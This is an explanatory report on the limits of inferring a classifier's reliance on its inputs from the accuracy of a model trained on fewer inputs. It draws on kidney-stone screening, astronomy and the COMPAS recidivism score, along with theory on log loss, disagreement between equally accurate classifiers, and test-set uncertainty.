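# Does matching accuracy with fewer inputs show which inputs a classifier relies on?

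## What is the experiment, and what is it taken to show?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or patients into probably ill or probably healthy. Its inputs, also called features, are the pieces of information it receives about each case, such as a patient's age, a word in a message or a pixel in a picture. In training, an algorithm goes through many cases that come with the right answer (the label) and adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit those labels well. Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, describe a typical case from astronomy. Telescopes on the ground photograph brief flashes from particle showers in the atmosphere, and a classifier uses the width, length and brightness of each image to tell whether a gamma ray or a cosmic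 ray set off the shower. It learns from simulated showers, for which the right answer is known.

A classifier can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so researchers test it on labelled cases held out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these cases that it gets right. Many papers also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

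A classifier's inputs usually carry overlapping information. Two inputs are correlated when they tend to vary together, and redundant when they carry the same information about the label, so that one can replace the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which the label equals X1, and X2 is X1 plus a little noise. X2 predicts the label well on its own but adds nothing when X1 is also available. The telescope data contain a less artificial example. Astronomers calculate the density of an image from its brightness, width and length, so a classifier that has those three inputs already has the information in the density. An input that predicts the label because it is correlated with another quantity is a proxy for that quantity.

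### The experiment

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Clinically Significant Nephrolithiasis*, ran the experiment with classifiers that screen for kidney stones. They trained a neural network, a classifier built from layers of simple numerical units, on ten routine items from patients' records at three Taiwanese hospitals, including age, sex, body mass index and urine acidity. This was the full model, meaning the one trained on all the available inputs. They then picked the three inputs with the most influence on its output, according to a scoring method called Shapley value analysis: the red blood cell count in the urine, an estimate of kidney function, and the urine's specific gravity. They trained a second network, the reduced model, on these three alone and tested both networks on the same 1,523 held-out patients. The full model classified 92.7% of them correctly, with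 an AUROC of 0.968, and the reduced model 88.3%, with an AUROC of 0.943. Chen and colleagues called the reduced model's performance "competitive" and took it to confirm the predictive power of the three inputs.

A reduced model reaches accuracy parity when its accuracy equals the full model's or falls within a stated margin of it. Chen and colleagues stated no margin, and whether their result counts as parity depends on it. The gap of 4.4 points comes to about 67 patients and consists of false alarms. Both networks caught between 87% and 88% of the patients with stones, but false alarms among the 1,123 patients without stones rose from about 60 to about 129. That increase could still be acceptable for a cheap first screen. It is sensible for a hospital to ask whether three measurements do nearly as well as ten, and the experiment is the right way to find out.

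Sometimes the model with fewer inputs is more accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Multi-Algorithm R Shiny Application for Predictive Modeling and Analytics*, Wenzheng, Agyemang and colleagues (2025) trained ten kinds of classifier to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using 451 measurements of their handwriting. They then trained all ten again on only "air_time" and "paper_time", the time the pen spends above the page and on it. On the test cases, every reduced model was at least as accurate as its full counterpart, and the neural network's accuracy rose from 79% to 91%. Wenzheng and colleagues call the two inputs "critical predictors" of the disease. But the dataset covers only 174 people, about 53 of them in the test set, so the reduced neural network classified only about six more people correctly. Each of the two names also covers a group of columns, one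 per handwriting task, so with 25 tasks there could be as many as fifty inputs. In the best-known use of the experiment, a classifier with two inputs matched the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial score for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend.

### Four claims that run together

Readers of such a result can take it to support any of four claims:

- (a) The few inputs suffice for this accuracy.
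- (b) The other inputs add no information about the label.
- (c) The full model uses the few inputs and ignores the rest.
- (d) The few inputs cause the outcome.

The experiment directly establishes sufficiency, claim (a), because the reduced model uses only those inputs and reaches that accuracy. Some papers claim only sufficiency. In *Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* (2025), a network classifies matrices by an algebraic property called monotonicity. Retrained on just two numbers computed from each matrix, it classified 95.1% of 36,000 matrices correctly, about 4 points less than a model with more inputs. The paper tests only whether the two numbers suffice for reasonably high accuracy, and it attributes the difference to the other inputs.

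Claim (b) is about the data and needs more evidence. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tries to predict from activity logs when AI agents will fail at a task. It grouped 14 strongly correlated inputs into clusters and kept one input from each. On one dataset the remaining inputs reached an AUROC of 0.713, 90% of the full set's, and the paper concludes that the signal sits in a small number of independent dimensions. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the 90% overstates how much predictive performance was kept. The full set must have scored about 0.79, which means the smaller set kept a little under three quarters of its lead over guessing. The discarded inputs seem to have carried some information that was missing from the remaining ones, even though they were correlated.

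Even an exact match would not settle (b), since a training procedure can fail to extract information that the data contain. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that a model may fit poorly and miss relevant inputs, or leave informative ones unused because others duplicate them.

With (c) the subject changes again, to how one particular trained model arrives at its outputs. *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis* (2026), a study of liver scarring, removed one input at a time from a small neural network's data and retrained the network each time. Removing AST, a liver enzyme, lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.74, and removing any other input made almost no difference. From this, the paper suggests that the network uses several correlated inputs rather than depending on a single one. That may be true, but the figures would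 be the same if the original network had relied entirely on AST and the retrained one had used another input correlated with it. The handwriting study raises a different problem for (c). If the full neural network had been ignoring everything except pen times, it is hard to see why removing the other inputs should have improved it by 12 points.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring the importance of inputs, state that importance for prediction does not imply a causal effect. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, demonstrates the difference with simulated players whose decision rule is known. The players chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs, and in one condition they chose only by past rewards, apart from some random choices. Xie trained a language model to predict their next choice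 from their earlier choices alone, with every reward deleted. Its average loss, a measure of error, was 0.475, compared with 0.392 with the rewards included and 1.386 for guessing. Past choices alone thus gave most of the improvement over guessing, although the players' rule gave them no weight of their own. They helped because a player tends to stay with an option that yields high rewards, so past choices partly reflect past rewards.

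Few researchers would defend the step to (d). They could much more easily move from (a), "these inputs are enough", to (c), "these are the inputs the classifier uses", without noticing. The rest of this report is mainly about that step.

### Three procedures

Part of the confusion comes from the word "ablation", which researchers use for two different operations. A third procedure, attribution, often appears beside them.

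| Procedure | What the researcher does | Models compared | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining ablation | Removes inputs and trains a new model without them | Two | How well can a model do without these inputs? |
| Fixed-model ablation | Removes, scrambles or replaces inputs of a trained model and leaves the model as it is | One, with its inputs intact and altered | How much does this model depend on these inputs? |
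| Attribution | Computes a score for each input that divides up a model's output or performance | Usually one | What share of this model's output or performance goes to each input? |

The experiment is a retraining ablation, which removes all but a few inputs and trains a new model on those that remain. Claim (c) is about reliance, the degree to which a given trained model's outputs change when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) object that this kind of experiment compares two models, one trained with an input and one trained without it, so it does not measure how much either model relies on that input. They call what it measures algorithm reliance, because the two models share a training algorithm. They distinguish this from model reliance, which they measure by scrambling an input of one fixed model.

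In the telescope study, Pagliaro and La Barbera removed image width and retrained two classifiers. The random forest classifier lost 1.44 points of its quality score of 5.79, while the LightGBM classifier lost 0.13 of 6.73. Both used the same showers and inputs, and only the training algorithm differed. Pagliaro and La Barbera still recommend retraining ablation over the alternatives, which is reasonable for their purpose. They want to know how much performance would suffer if a measurement were unavailable, and they say that this is a different question from which inputs a trained model relies on.

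*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) studies leave-one-covariate-out importance, which is retraining ablation with a single input removed. The paper distinguishes an input's importance in the population from its importance to a given model, and its stated aim is to measure the second. But it compares the trained model with another trained without the input, and by Fisher and colleagues' argument, such a comparison cannot measure importance to a given model.

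### Two copies of one reading

A small example shows where the inference fails. Suppose the label is the result of a fair coin toss. An instrument reads the coin correctly 80% of the time, and the data include each reading twice, as inputs X1 and X2. Two classifiers have access to both inputs, but f1 always outputs X1 and f2 always outputs X2. Each is right 80% of the time.

Run the experiment on either of them. A model retrained on X1 alone also scores 80%, so parity is exact. Claim (a) holds, since X1 suffices. Claim (b) holds as well, since X2 adds nothing to X1. For f1, claim (c) happens to be true. For f2 it is as false as it could be, because f2 never used X1 at all. (Claim (d) is false for both: the coin causes the reading, and the reading does nothing to the coin.)

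The experiment could not have distinguished f1 from f2, because the only fact it uses about the full model is its accuracy, which is the same for both. Comparing their answers would not help either, because they agree on every case. Telling them apart requires changing an input. One way is to shuffle the X1 column, giving each case the X1 value of another case chosen at random, while leaving X2 unchanged. The shuffled values are unrelated to the coin, so f1's accuracy falls to 50%, while f2's stays at 80%.

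Exact copies of an input are rare in real data, but near-substitutes are enough for a retrained classifier to keep most of its accuracy. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained classifiers on a catalogue of 3.65 million stars, galaxies and quasars (the very bright cores of some distant galaxies). Their inputs were brightness in several bands, colours, apparent size and redshift, the stretching of an object's light, which for distant objects grows with distance. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which averages a score over the three classes. Each class's score combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of objects assigned to the class that belong there. With twelve inputs they reached 0.983, the same as with all 25. Dropping redshift and retraining lowered the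 score by 0.03, to 0.954, while shuffling redshift in the already trained classifier lowered it by 0.53. Shuffling produces some combinations of inputs that no real object has, which may explain part of the larger loss. Still, the retraining result alone would have suggested that redshift was a minor input, when the trained classifier relied on it more than on all the others together. The retrained classifier could do without redshift because several colours track the redshift of galaxies closely, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.89.

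The two classifiers also made different mistakes. The classifier with redshift recognised 1.6% of galaxies at redshifts between 1.5 and 2, while the one without it recognised 68%. The training survey contains hardly any galaxies that far away, so the classifier with redshift had learned to treat a high redshift as a sign of a quasar. The test set of 547,847 objects included only 306 such galaxies, too few to change the overall score much. Sadeghi and Karami expect that in a deeper survey, where distant galaxies are common, the same failure would affect a substantial part of the sample.

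## What did the two-input match with COMPAS establish?

US courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Northpointe, which trades as equivant, sells it and keeps the exact formula secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS then produces one score from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new crime (the general score) and another for the risk of a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

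Outsiders can study these scores because ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained them for defendants assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It published them in 2016 with an analysis in which it accused COMPAS of racial bias. The resulting dataset covers 7,214 people and includes their age, sex, current charge, criminal record and COMPAS scores, and whether the police arrested them again within two years. It lacks the answers to most of the questionnaire.

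### The comparison and its replication

In the undergraduate thesis *Accuracy and Racial Biases of Recidivism Prediction Instruments*, Dressel (2017) investigated whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than people do. The published version, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), became the standard example of a simple rule matching a complicated one.

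Dressel and Farid recruited 400 volunteers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from a random sample of 1,000. Each description gave seven facts: age, sex, the charge, its severity, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. The volunteers predicted whether each defendant would reoffend and learned after every answer whether they were right. Individually, they were right a little over 60% of the time. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers about each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

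Dressel and Farid also fitted a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a new crime if the total is high enough. It was right 66% of the time using only age and the number of previous convictions, according to Motherboard's *Bail Algorithms Are As Accurate As Random People Doing an Online Survey* (2018).

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with new volunteers and the same 1,000 defendants. They also trained a linear classifier of their own on the other 6,214 cases, using the same few facts that their volunteers saw. Their results were close to the original ones:

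| Predictor | Dressel and Farid | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Individual volunteers, told after each answer if they were right | 62–63% | 64% |
| Individual volunteers, not told | – | 62% |
| Volunteers' pooled answers | 67% | – |
| COMPAS | 65% | 65% |
| Linear classifier, age and convictions | 66% | – |
| Linear classifier, the volunteers' facts | – | 68% |

All these accuracies lie in a narrow range. Since 48% of the 1,000 defendants reoffended, a rule that predicted "no new crime" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time, and no accuracy in the table is more than 16 points higher. A rule with only one input can also reach this range. *Recidivism*, a blog post about one-rule classifiers, describes a rule that predicted a new crime for anyone with more than two earlier offences. On 1,443 held-out cases from Broward County, it was right 65.7% of the time, about as often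 as COMPAS.

This last result is a problem for inferring how COMPAS works from a match in accuracy. If the two-input match showed that COMPAS relies on age and criminal record, the one-input match would show by the same reasoning that it relies on criminal record alone.

### What Dressel and Farid claimed

In their abstract, Dressel and Farid call the two-input classifier "nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137 features". "Equivalent" could mean equally accurate or working in the same way. The evidence is about accuracy, and so was the claim they defended when critics objected. Farid told Motherboard that they did not mean to call COMPAS good or bad, but wanted courts to know how accurate it is before deciding how much weight to give it.

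Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), who have no ties to the company, point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS did beat the individual volunteers in Dressel and Farid's comparison by a small but statistically significant margin. Only the volunteers' pooled answers matched it. Holsinger and colleagues add that the volunteers had an easier task than a judge has, because every fact they saw was relevant and they could learn from their mistakes as they went.

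Two methods with equal accuracy can also disagree about many individuals. Dartmouth College reported that the pooled volunteers and COMPAS made the same prediction for 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. With accuracies of 67% and 65.2%, they could have agreed on as many as 98%. For the other 308 defendants, one of the two must have been right and the other wrong, and the accuracies imply that the volunteers were right about roughly 163 of them and COMPAS about 145. For almost a third of the defendants, then, the prediction depended on which method the court used. These figures compare COMPAS with the volunteers, not with the two-input classifier, whose agreement with COMPAS could be higher or lower and can't be determined from its 66% accuracy.

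### Another company's score

In the kidney-stone and handwriting experiments, the same researchers trained both the full and the reduced models. Dressel and Farid did not have the questionnaire answers they needed to train a full model, so they compared their small classifier with a score that someone else had designed.

The two classifiers therefore differed in several ways besides the number of inputs. Dressel and Farid fitted their classifier to arrests in Broward County and tested it on people from the same county, while Northpointe sells COMPAS across the country. This gives the small classifier an advantage of unknown size. The comparison also cannot show that the rest of the questionnaire carries no further information about reoffending, since COMPAS might use it poorly. Testing that would require training a model on the full set of answers, which outsiders do not have.

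In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant raised the related objection that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their rule on the same sample, which would exaggerate its accuracy. This is unlikely to explain the match, because Lin and colleagues tested their classifier on defendants they had kept out of training, and it still did slightly better than COMPAS. The company's call for an external test, on people from somewhere else, is harder to dismiss.

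Lin and colleagues partly answered it with two datasets from other states. These used a different risk tool, the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), and included ten further risk factors, such as education, employment and drug use. Adding the ten factors to the linear classifier improved its ranking of people by risk but hardly changed its accuracy. Accuracy alone would suggest that a few inputs suffice. It was too coarse to reflect the added factors' contribution because only 9% of people in one dataset and 29% in the other reoffended, so the best yes-or-no prediction was "no" for nearly everyone, with or without those factors.

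The same problem affects Lin and colleagues' figures for violent crime in Broward County. COMPAS and their linear classifier were both 89% accurate, but 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been just as accurate.

The replication is a limited check on the two-input result. Lin and colleagues confirmed that people and a small classifier can match COMPAS on the original 1,000 defendants. But they had no more of the COMPAS questionnaire than Dressel and Farid, and the ten additional factors belong to another tool. The replication was also mainly about people, who did worse than the algorithms in the three other datasets. Scientific American noted that researchers from the earlier study contested those results.

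### How many inputs does COMPAS have?

The result was striking because of the contrast between 2 inputs and 137, which equivant disputed at once. The company said that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". It wrote that the great majority of the 137 items are "needs factors", which help officials decide what treatment or support a person should get and are not used in the risk score. Dressel and Farid replied, through Motherboard, that their classifier was as accurate as COMPAS regardless of how many inputs COMPAS used.

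That is a good answer to whether courts need COMPAS to reach this accuracy. But the number of items in the score matters a good deal for determining what COMPAS relies on, because an item that was never in the score can't be counted as one that was included unnecessarily.

The most useful count comes from Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, who worked through the company's own documentation. COMPAS first combines groups of questionnaire items into subscales, such as one for substance abuse, and then combines the subscales with two ages: the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. For the violent score the documentation gives this formula, in which each w is a positive weight that the company does not disclose:

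violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation/education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The result is a raw score, which COMPAS converts to the scale from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. The general score has the same structure but uses subscales for criminal involvement, vocation/education and substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues could calculate only some of the items from public records:

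| Subscale | Items they had | Score it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| Vocation/education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

On this account, each score uses 26 questionnaire items and the two ages. The company's figure of six may count each subscale as a single input, although the documented formula has five terms. Both sides of the public argument were partly right, since most of the 137 items do not enter the risk scores, but far more than six questionnaire answers do.

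### Reconstructing the score

Rudin and colleagues then asked how the COMPAS scores themselves depend on age and criminal record, which the accuracy comparison had not addressed. They rejected the obvious method, fitting a model to predict the score from the available inputs and reading off its weights, because so many of the real inputs are missing. For example, if young defendants also tend to have no job, a model fitted with age but not employment will attribute the effects of both to age.

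Their alternative uses the lowest score at each age. It assumes that COMPAS adds up a separate contribution from each term, and that no subscale can lower the score. A person's score is then a contribution from age plus whatever their record, work history and drug use add. Among 40-year-old defendants, those with no record, no drug problem and a steady job have nothing added, so they have the lowest score, and it comes from age alone. The lowest scores at every age form the lower edge of a plot of scores against age, and that edge shows how the score depends on age.

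The method works only if such a person is in the data at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal record but not for work or drug use. The 2018 preprint *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, by Rudin, Wang and Coker, gives some indirect support. At many ages, several people without a record shared exactly the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if other factors had added different amounts to their scores.

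If the documented formula were literally correct, the edge would be a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found a curve, which they approximated with three line segments for the general score:

- up to about age 33: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from about 33 to 50: −0.033 × age − 0.961
- from about 50: −0.021 × age − 1.534

By this estimate the age contribution falls by 0.56 points between 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between 50 and 60. The curve for the violent score is steeper at the start. Each additional year before about 22 lowers that score nearly eight times as much as a year after 48. (For people whose first arrest is the current one, the two ages in the formula are equal, so the edge could combine the effects of both. Rudin and colleagues looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and could not find one.)

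Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each person's general score and tried to explain the remainder by criminal record. They had all four items of the criminal involvement subscale, which count arrests, jail sentences of at least 30 days, prison terms and probation sentences. Neither the number of earlier charges nor the sum of the four items showed a clear relationship with the remainder. Several kinds of flexible model trained on these items predicted the original score much better than the remainder. Older people have had more time to build up a record, so the record had partly been a proxy for age, and it explained surprisingly little once age was subtracted. They concluded that the general score depends heavily on age and seems to depend only weakly on criminal history. For the violent score, they found a small contribution from the history of violence.

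If this is right, criminal record, one of the two inputs that suffice to match COMPAS's accuracy, may contribute little to the COMPAS score. It predicts reoffending well enough for a small classifier to use, but COMPAS may get similar information from the items about work and drugs that outsiders cannot see.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked 22 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score. The criminal records they used may also contain errors or differ from what the county entered, and the county may have calculated some scores incorrectly. The most important weakness is that only the company knows the true formula, so nobody outside the company can check their conclusions.

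Part of their evidence also comes from a retraining ablation. To show that the age curve captured everything age contributes, they trained models with and without age to predict the remainder of the general score. The best model's typical error, on the raw score's scale, was 0.507 with age and 0.513 without it. They inferred that age plays no further part. But the models without age still had age at first arrest, which could replace much of the missing information.

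Rudin and colleagues made the same comparison for race, and the best model's error was 0.506 with race and 0.521 without it. This weakens ProPublica's conclusion that being African American raises the COMPAS score, which was based on a model that predicted scores partly from race. As they argue, an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race, particularly when a model without race is almost as accurate. They go further and hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. The small difference in error is not enough to support this hypothesis, because the remaining inputs could be acting as proxies for race. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici took a more careful approach in a separate analysis, which looks for the accurate imitations of COMPAS that depend most and least on race.

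The lower edge is better evidence, because it comes from the scores COMPAS gave and does not depend on how well another model performs. The developers' 2020 reply strengthened it. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote that the published formula was an informal description for practitioners, and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the scope of the guide. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), who quote the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take this to mean that COMPAS may well transform age before weighting it, as the curve suggests.

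On criminal history, Jackson and Mendoza noted that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, the plot of the remainder against criminal involvement showed a somewhat clearer lower edge. They now thought that cleaner records might let them recover how COMPAS depends on criminal history. Calling that dependence "weak" was therefore too confident. The public data show a strong dependence on age but leave the contribution of criminal record uncertain.

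### What a court can take from the match

Good evidence supports Dressel and Farid's practical conclusion that, on the Broward County data, a rule simple enough to work out by hand predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. Rudin and colleagues cite similar results from other datasets and give a short example of such a rule. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend using it, but anyone can see what it does and object to it. Since COMPAS is no more accurate on these data, a court that pays for a secret score should be able to point to some other advantage over a rule like this.

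The match does not show that COMPAS works like the simple rule, and a judge who believed it did could make a serious mistake by assuming that a long criminal record had already raised the defendant's score. Rudin and colleagues list people for whom this seems not to have happened. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but had a violent score of 1, the lowest possible. The researchers cannot tell whether someone entered the record incorrectly or the formula gave it little weight, and the two-input classifier's accuracy does not settle the question.

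## What does equal accuracy prove by itself?

The COMPAS comparison had specific weaknesses. For example, outsiders could not retrain the full model. But equal accuracy would still prove less than it seems to if the same researchers trained both models, each model was the best possible one for its inputs, and the reported accuracies were exactly right. This is because accuracy depends only on which label a classifier picks, not on how probable that label is.

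### Equal accuracy and equal information

Claim (b), that the other inputs add no information about the label, has an exact form. Call the few inputs S, the remaining inputs R and the label Y. R adds nothing to S if

P(Y | S, R) = P(Y | S)

Once the few inputs S are known, learning the other inputs R never changes the probability of any label Y. Statisticians call this conditional independence of Y and R given S.

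Checking for it requires a measure that responds to changes in probability. The usual one is log loss, also called cross-entropy. The classifier outputs a probability for each label, and its loss on a case is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. A probability of 90% for the correct label costs 0.11, 50% costs 0.69 and 10% costs 2.30. The average loss is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probabilities. For the best possible predictors, Ewald and colleagues give a formula for what an additional input is worth, and adding the inputs in R one at a time extends it to all of them:

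log loss with S − log loss with S and R = I(Y; R | S)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount of information R adds about Y once S is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Y and R are conditionally independent given S. So for the best possible predictors, equal log loss proves claim (b) and any gap disproves it.

Equal accuracy is weaker evidence. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with two classes, the most accurate classifier predicts class 1 whenever the probability of class 1 is above 50%. A further input can therefore raise the best possible accuracy only if it moves that probability from one side of 50% to the other in some cases.

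Take a group of patients for whom the few inputs put the probability of a disease (class 1) at 70%. A further input splits the group into two equal halves, with probabilities of 55% and 85%. The best prediction is "disease" for everyone, with or without the further input, and it is right for 70% of the group either way. Other measures do change:

| Measure, within this group | Few inputs | With the further input |
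|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.611 | 0.555 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The difference matters when someone acts on a threshold other than 50%. If a hospital operates only when the probability of disease exceeds 80%, it would operate on nobody in this group if it used only the few inputs, but on half the group if it also used the further one. If the split had been 45% and 95%, the best prediction for the first half would have changed to "no disease", and accuracy would have risen to 75%.

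Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this contrast in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*. They look for the smallest number of combinations of the inputs that can predict as well as all the inputs together. That number is large enough to preserve the probability of every label if prediction is measured by log loss, but it may only be large enough to preserve the most probable label if the measure is accuracy.

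If removing inputs loses little information about the label, the best achievable accuracy falls only slightly. *RaSE* (2020), a paper on combining classifiers trained on different subsets of inputs, shows that a few inputs are enough for the best possible accuracy if the label is conditionally independent of the others given those few. For the approximate case, a theorem in *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) gives an upper limit on the best achievable error after some inputs are removed, based on how much information they carried. But matching accuracy doesn't guarantee that no information was lost.

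Equal accuracy also does not prove claim (c), that the full model ignores the other inputs. Researchers usually train classifiers to minimise log loss or a similar measure, because accuracy is hard to optimise directly. In the example above, a model can reduce its loss by using the further input, although its accuracy stays at 70%. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) reports a similar case, in which the most accurate classifier possible did not use some inputs, but linear classifiers trained with three common loss functions all gave them non-zero weights. Even equal log loss would not prove (c), as the example of the two copies of the coin reading shows.

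### Best possible models and actual ones

So far we have assumed the best possible model for each set of inputs, but real models are seldom that good. *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (2020) gives an extreme example with two inputs that are nearly useless separately. Together they allow a linear classifier to get every case right, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar known case, gets every case wrong. In a second example, the results are reversed. A researcher who tried only one kind of classifier could therefore dismiss two inputs as worthless when they are enough to classify every case correctly.

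If a reduced model reaches 90% accuracy, then at least 90% is achievable with its inputs, whatever other models might do. The full model's accuracy is likewise only a minimum for what all the inputs can achieve, so equal accuracy doesn't show that 90% is the most any model could get from the full set.

More inputs can even make a trained model worse, because it has to estimate how to use each one from a limited number of cases. The best possible predictor doesn't have this problem, since it could ignore the added inputs. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, analyse the effect with artificial data in which every input carries some signal. They train a linear classifier on a growing share of the inputs while keeping the number of training cases fixed. The error on new cases first falls, because the classifier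 receives more signal. It then rises as the number of inputs approaches the point where a linear classifier can fit all the training cases perfectly. In their model, this happens when there are at most half as many inputs as training cases. Beyond that point the error falls again. In the version where all inputs are equally informative, the lowest error comes after this second fall.

In such data, a reduced model can match or beat a larger one even if every discarded input was informative. The loss from estimating more weights may cancel the gain from the extra information, and with more training cases the full model could become the more accurate one. This is an obvious possible explanation for the result of the handwriting study, which had 451 inputs and only about 120 people to train on. The reduced network's better result is a reason to use fewer inputs when data are that scarce, but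 it is very weak evidence that the other measurements carry no information about Alzheimer's disease.

### Equal totals can hide different predictions

COMPAS and the pooled volunteers had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. How much two equally accurate classifiers can disagree depends on their accuracy. Suppose each classifies 650 of 1,000 people correctly, and only two predictions are possible. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% of people, if they make the same 350 mistakes, to 70%, if none of their mistakes overlap (350 + 350 = 700 people). If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 45.5%.

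The maximum possible disagreement between two classifiers shrinks as their accuracy rises. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of cases, and the two kidney-stone networks can disagree on at most 19%. Matching accuracy at 65% is therefore much weaker evidence of similar predictions than matching accuracy at 95%.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a limit on how often two classifiers can disagree. If the second classifier's error rate is at most ε higher than the first's, the share of cases on which they disagree is at most ε plus twice the first's error rate. The paper also gives an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no inputs, where the label is positive if exactly one input is "yes". Four linear classifiers tie for the highest accuracy, 75%, and each gets a different group of 25 cases wrong. Any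 two of them disagree on half of the cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can also disagree considerably on real data. On 5,380 records based on the Broward County data, Marx and colleagues found the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, then searched for competitors at most one percentage point less accurate. One competitor gave a different prediction for 17% of people, and for 44% of people at least one competitor disagreed with the original classifier. When they instead compared 1,100 classifiers from a standard fitting program, the corresponding figures were only 7% and 10%. Retraining a few models and finding that they mostly agree therefore doesn't show that all equally accurate models would.

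These counts include only label changes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends them to risk estimates by counting people whose estimate changes by at least a chosen amount. In the hospital example, the two best predictors give everyone the same label, but their risk estimates for each person differ by 15 points.

An average can also hide a large change for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the cases and the reduced model's accuracy on it drops from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. A gain of 1.6 points on the other cases would cancel this. For rarer cases, such as the distant galaxies in the star catalogue, the effect on overall accuracy is too small to notice even without an offsetting gain.

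The choice between equally accurate models can also affect some groups more than others. On the data about violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that models within one point of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. A study that reports equal accuracy should at least give the accuracy for each group that matters, and each group needs enough test cases. With 50 test cases and an accuracy of 80%, the uncertainty is about 11 points either way.

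### What a limited number of test cases can show

The same uncertainty affects the overall figures. For an accuracy near 65% on 1,000 test cases, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points, in each direction, so a reported 65% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 68%.

If two models classified the same cases, however, their accuracies should not be treated as separate measurements. Only the cases on which they disagree help show which is more accurate, so the uncertainty of the difference depends on how often they disagree. With 1,000 test cases and equal observed accuracies, the 95% interval for the difference is about 2 points either way if the models disagree on 10% of cases, 3.4 points for 30%, and 5.2 points for 70%. The pooled volunteers were 1.8 points more accurate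 than COMPAS, and the interval for that difference runs from about 1.6 points in favour of COMPAS to 5.2 in favour of the volunteers.

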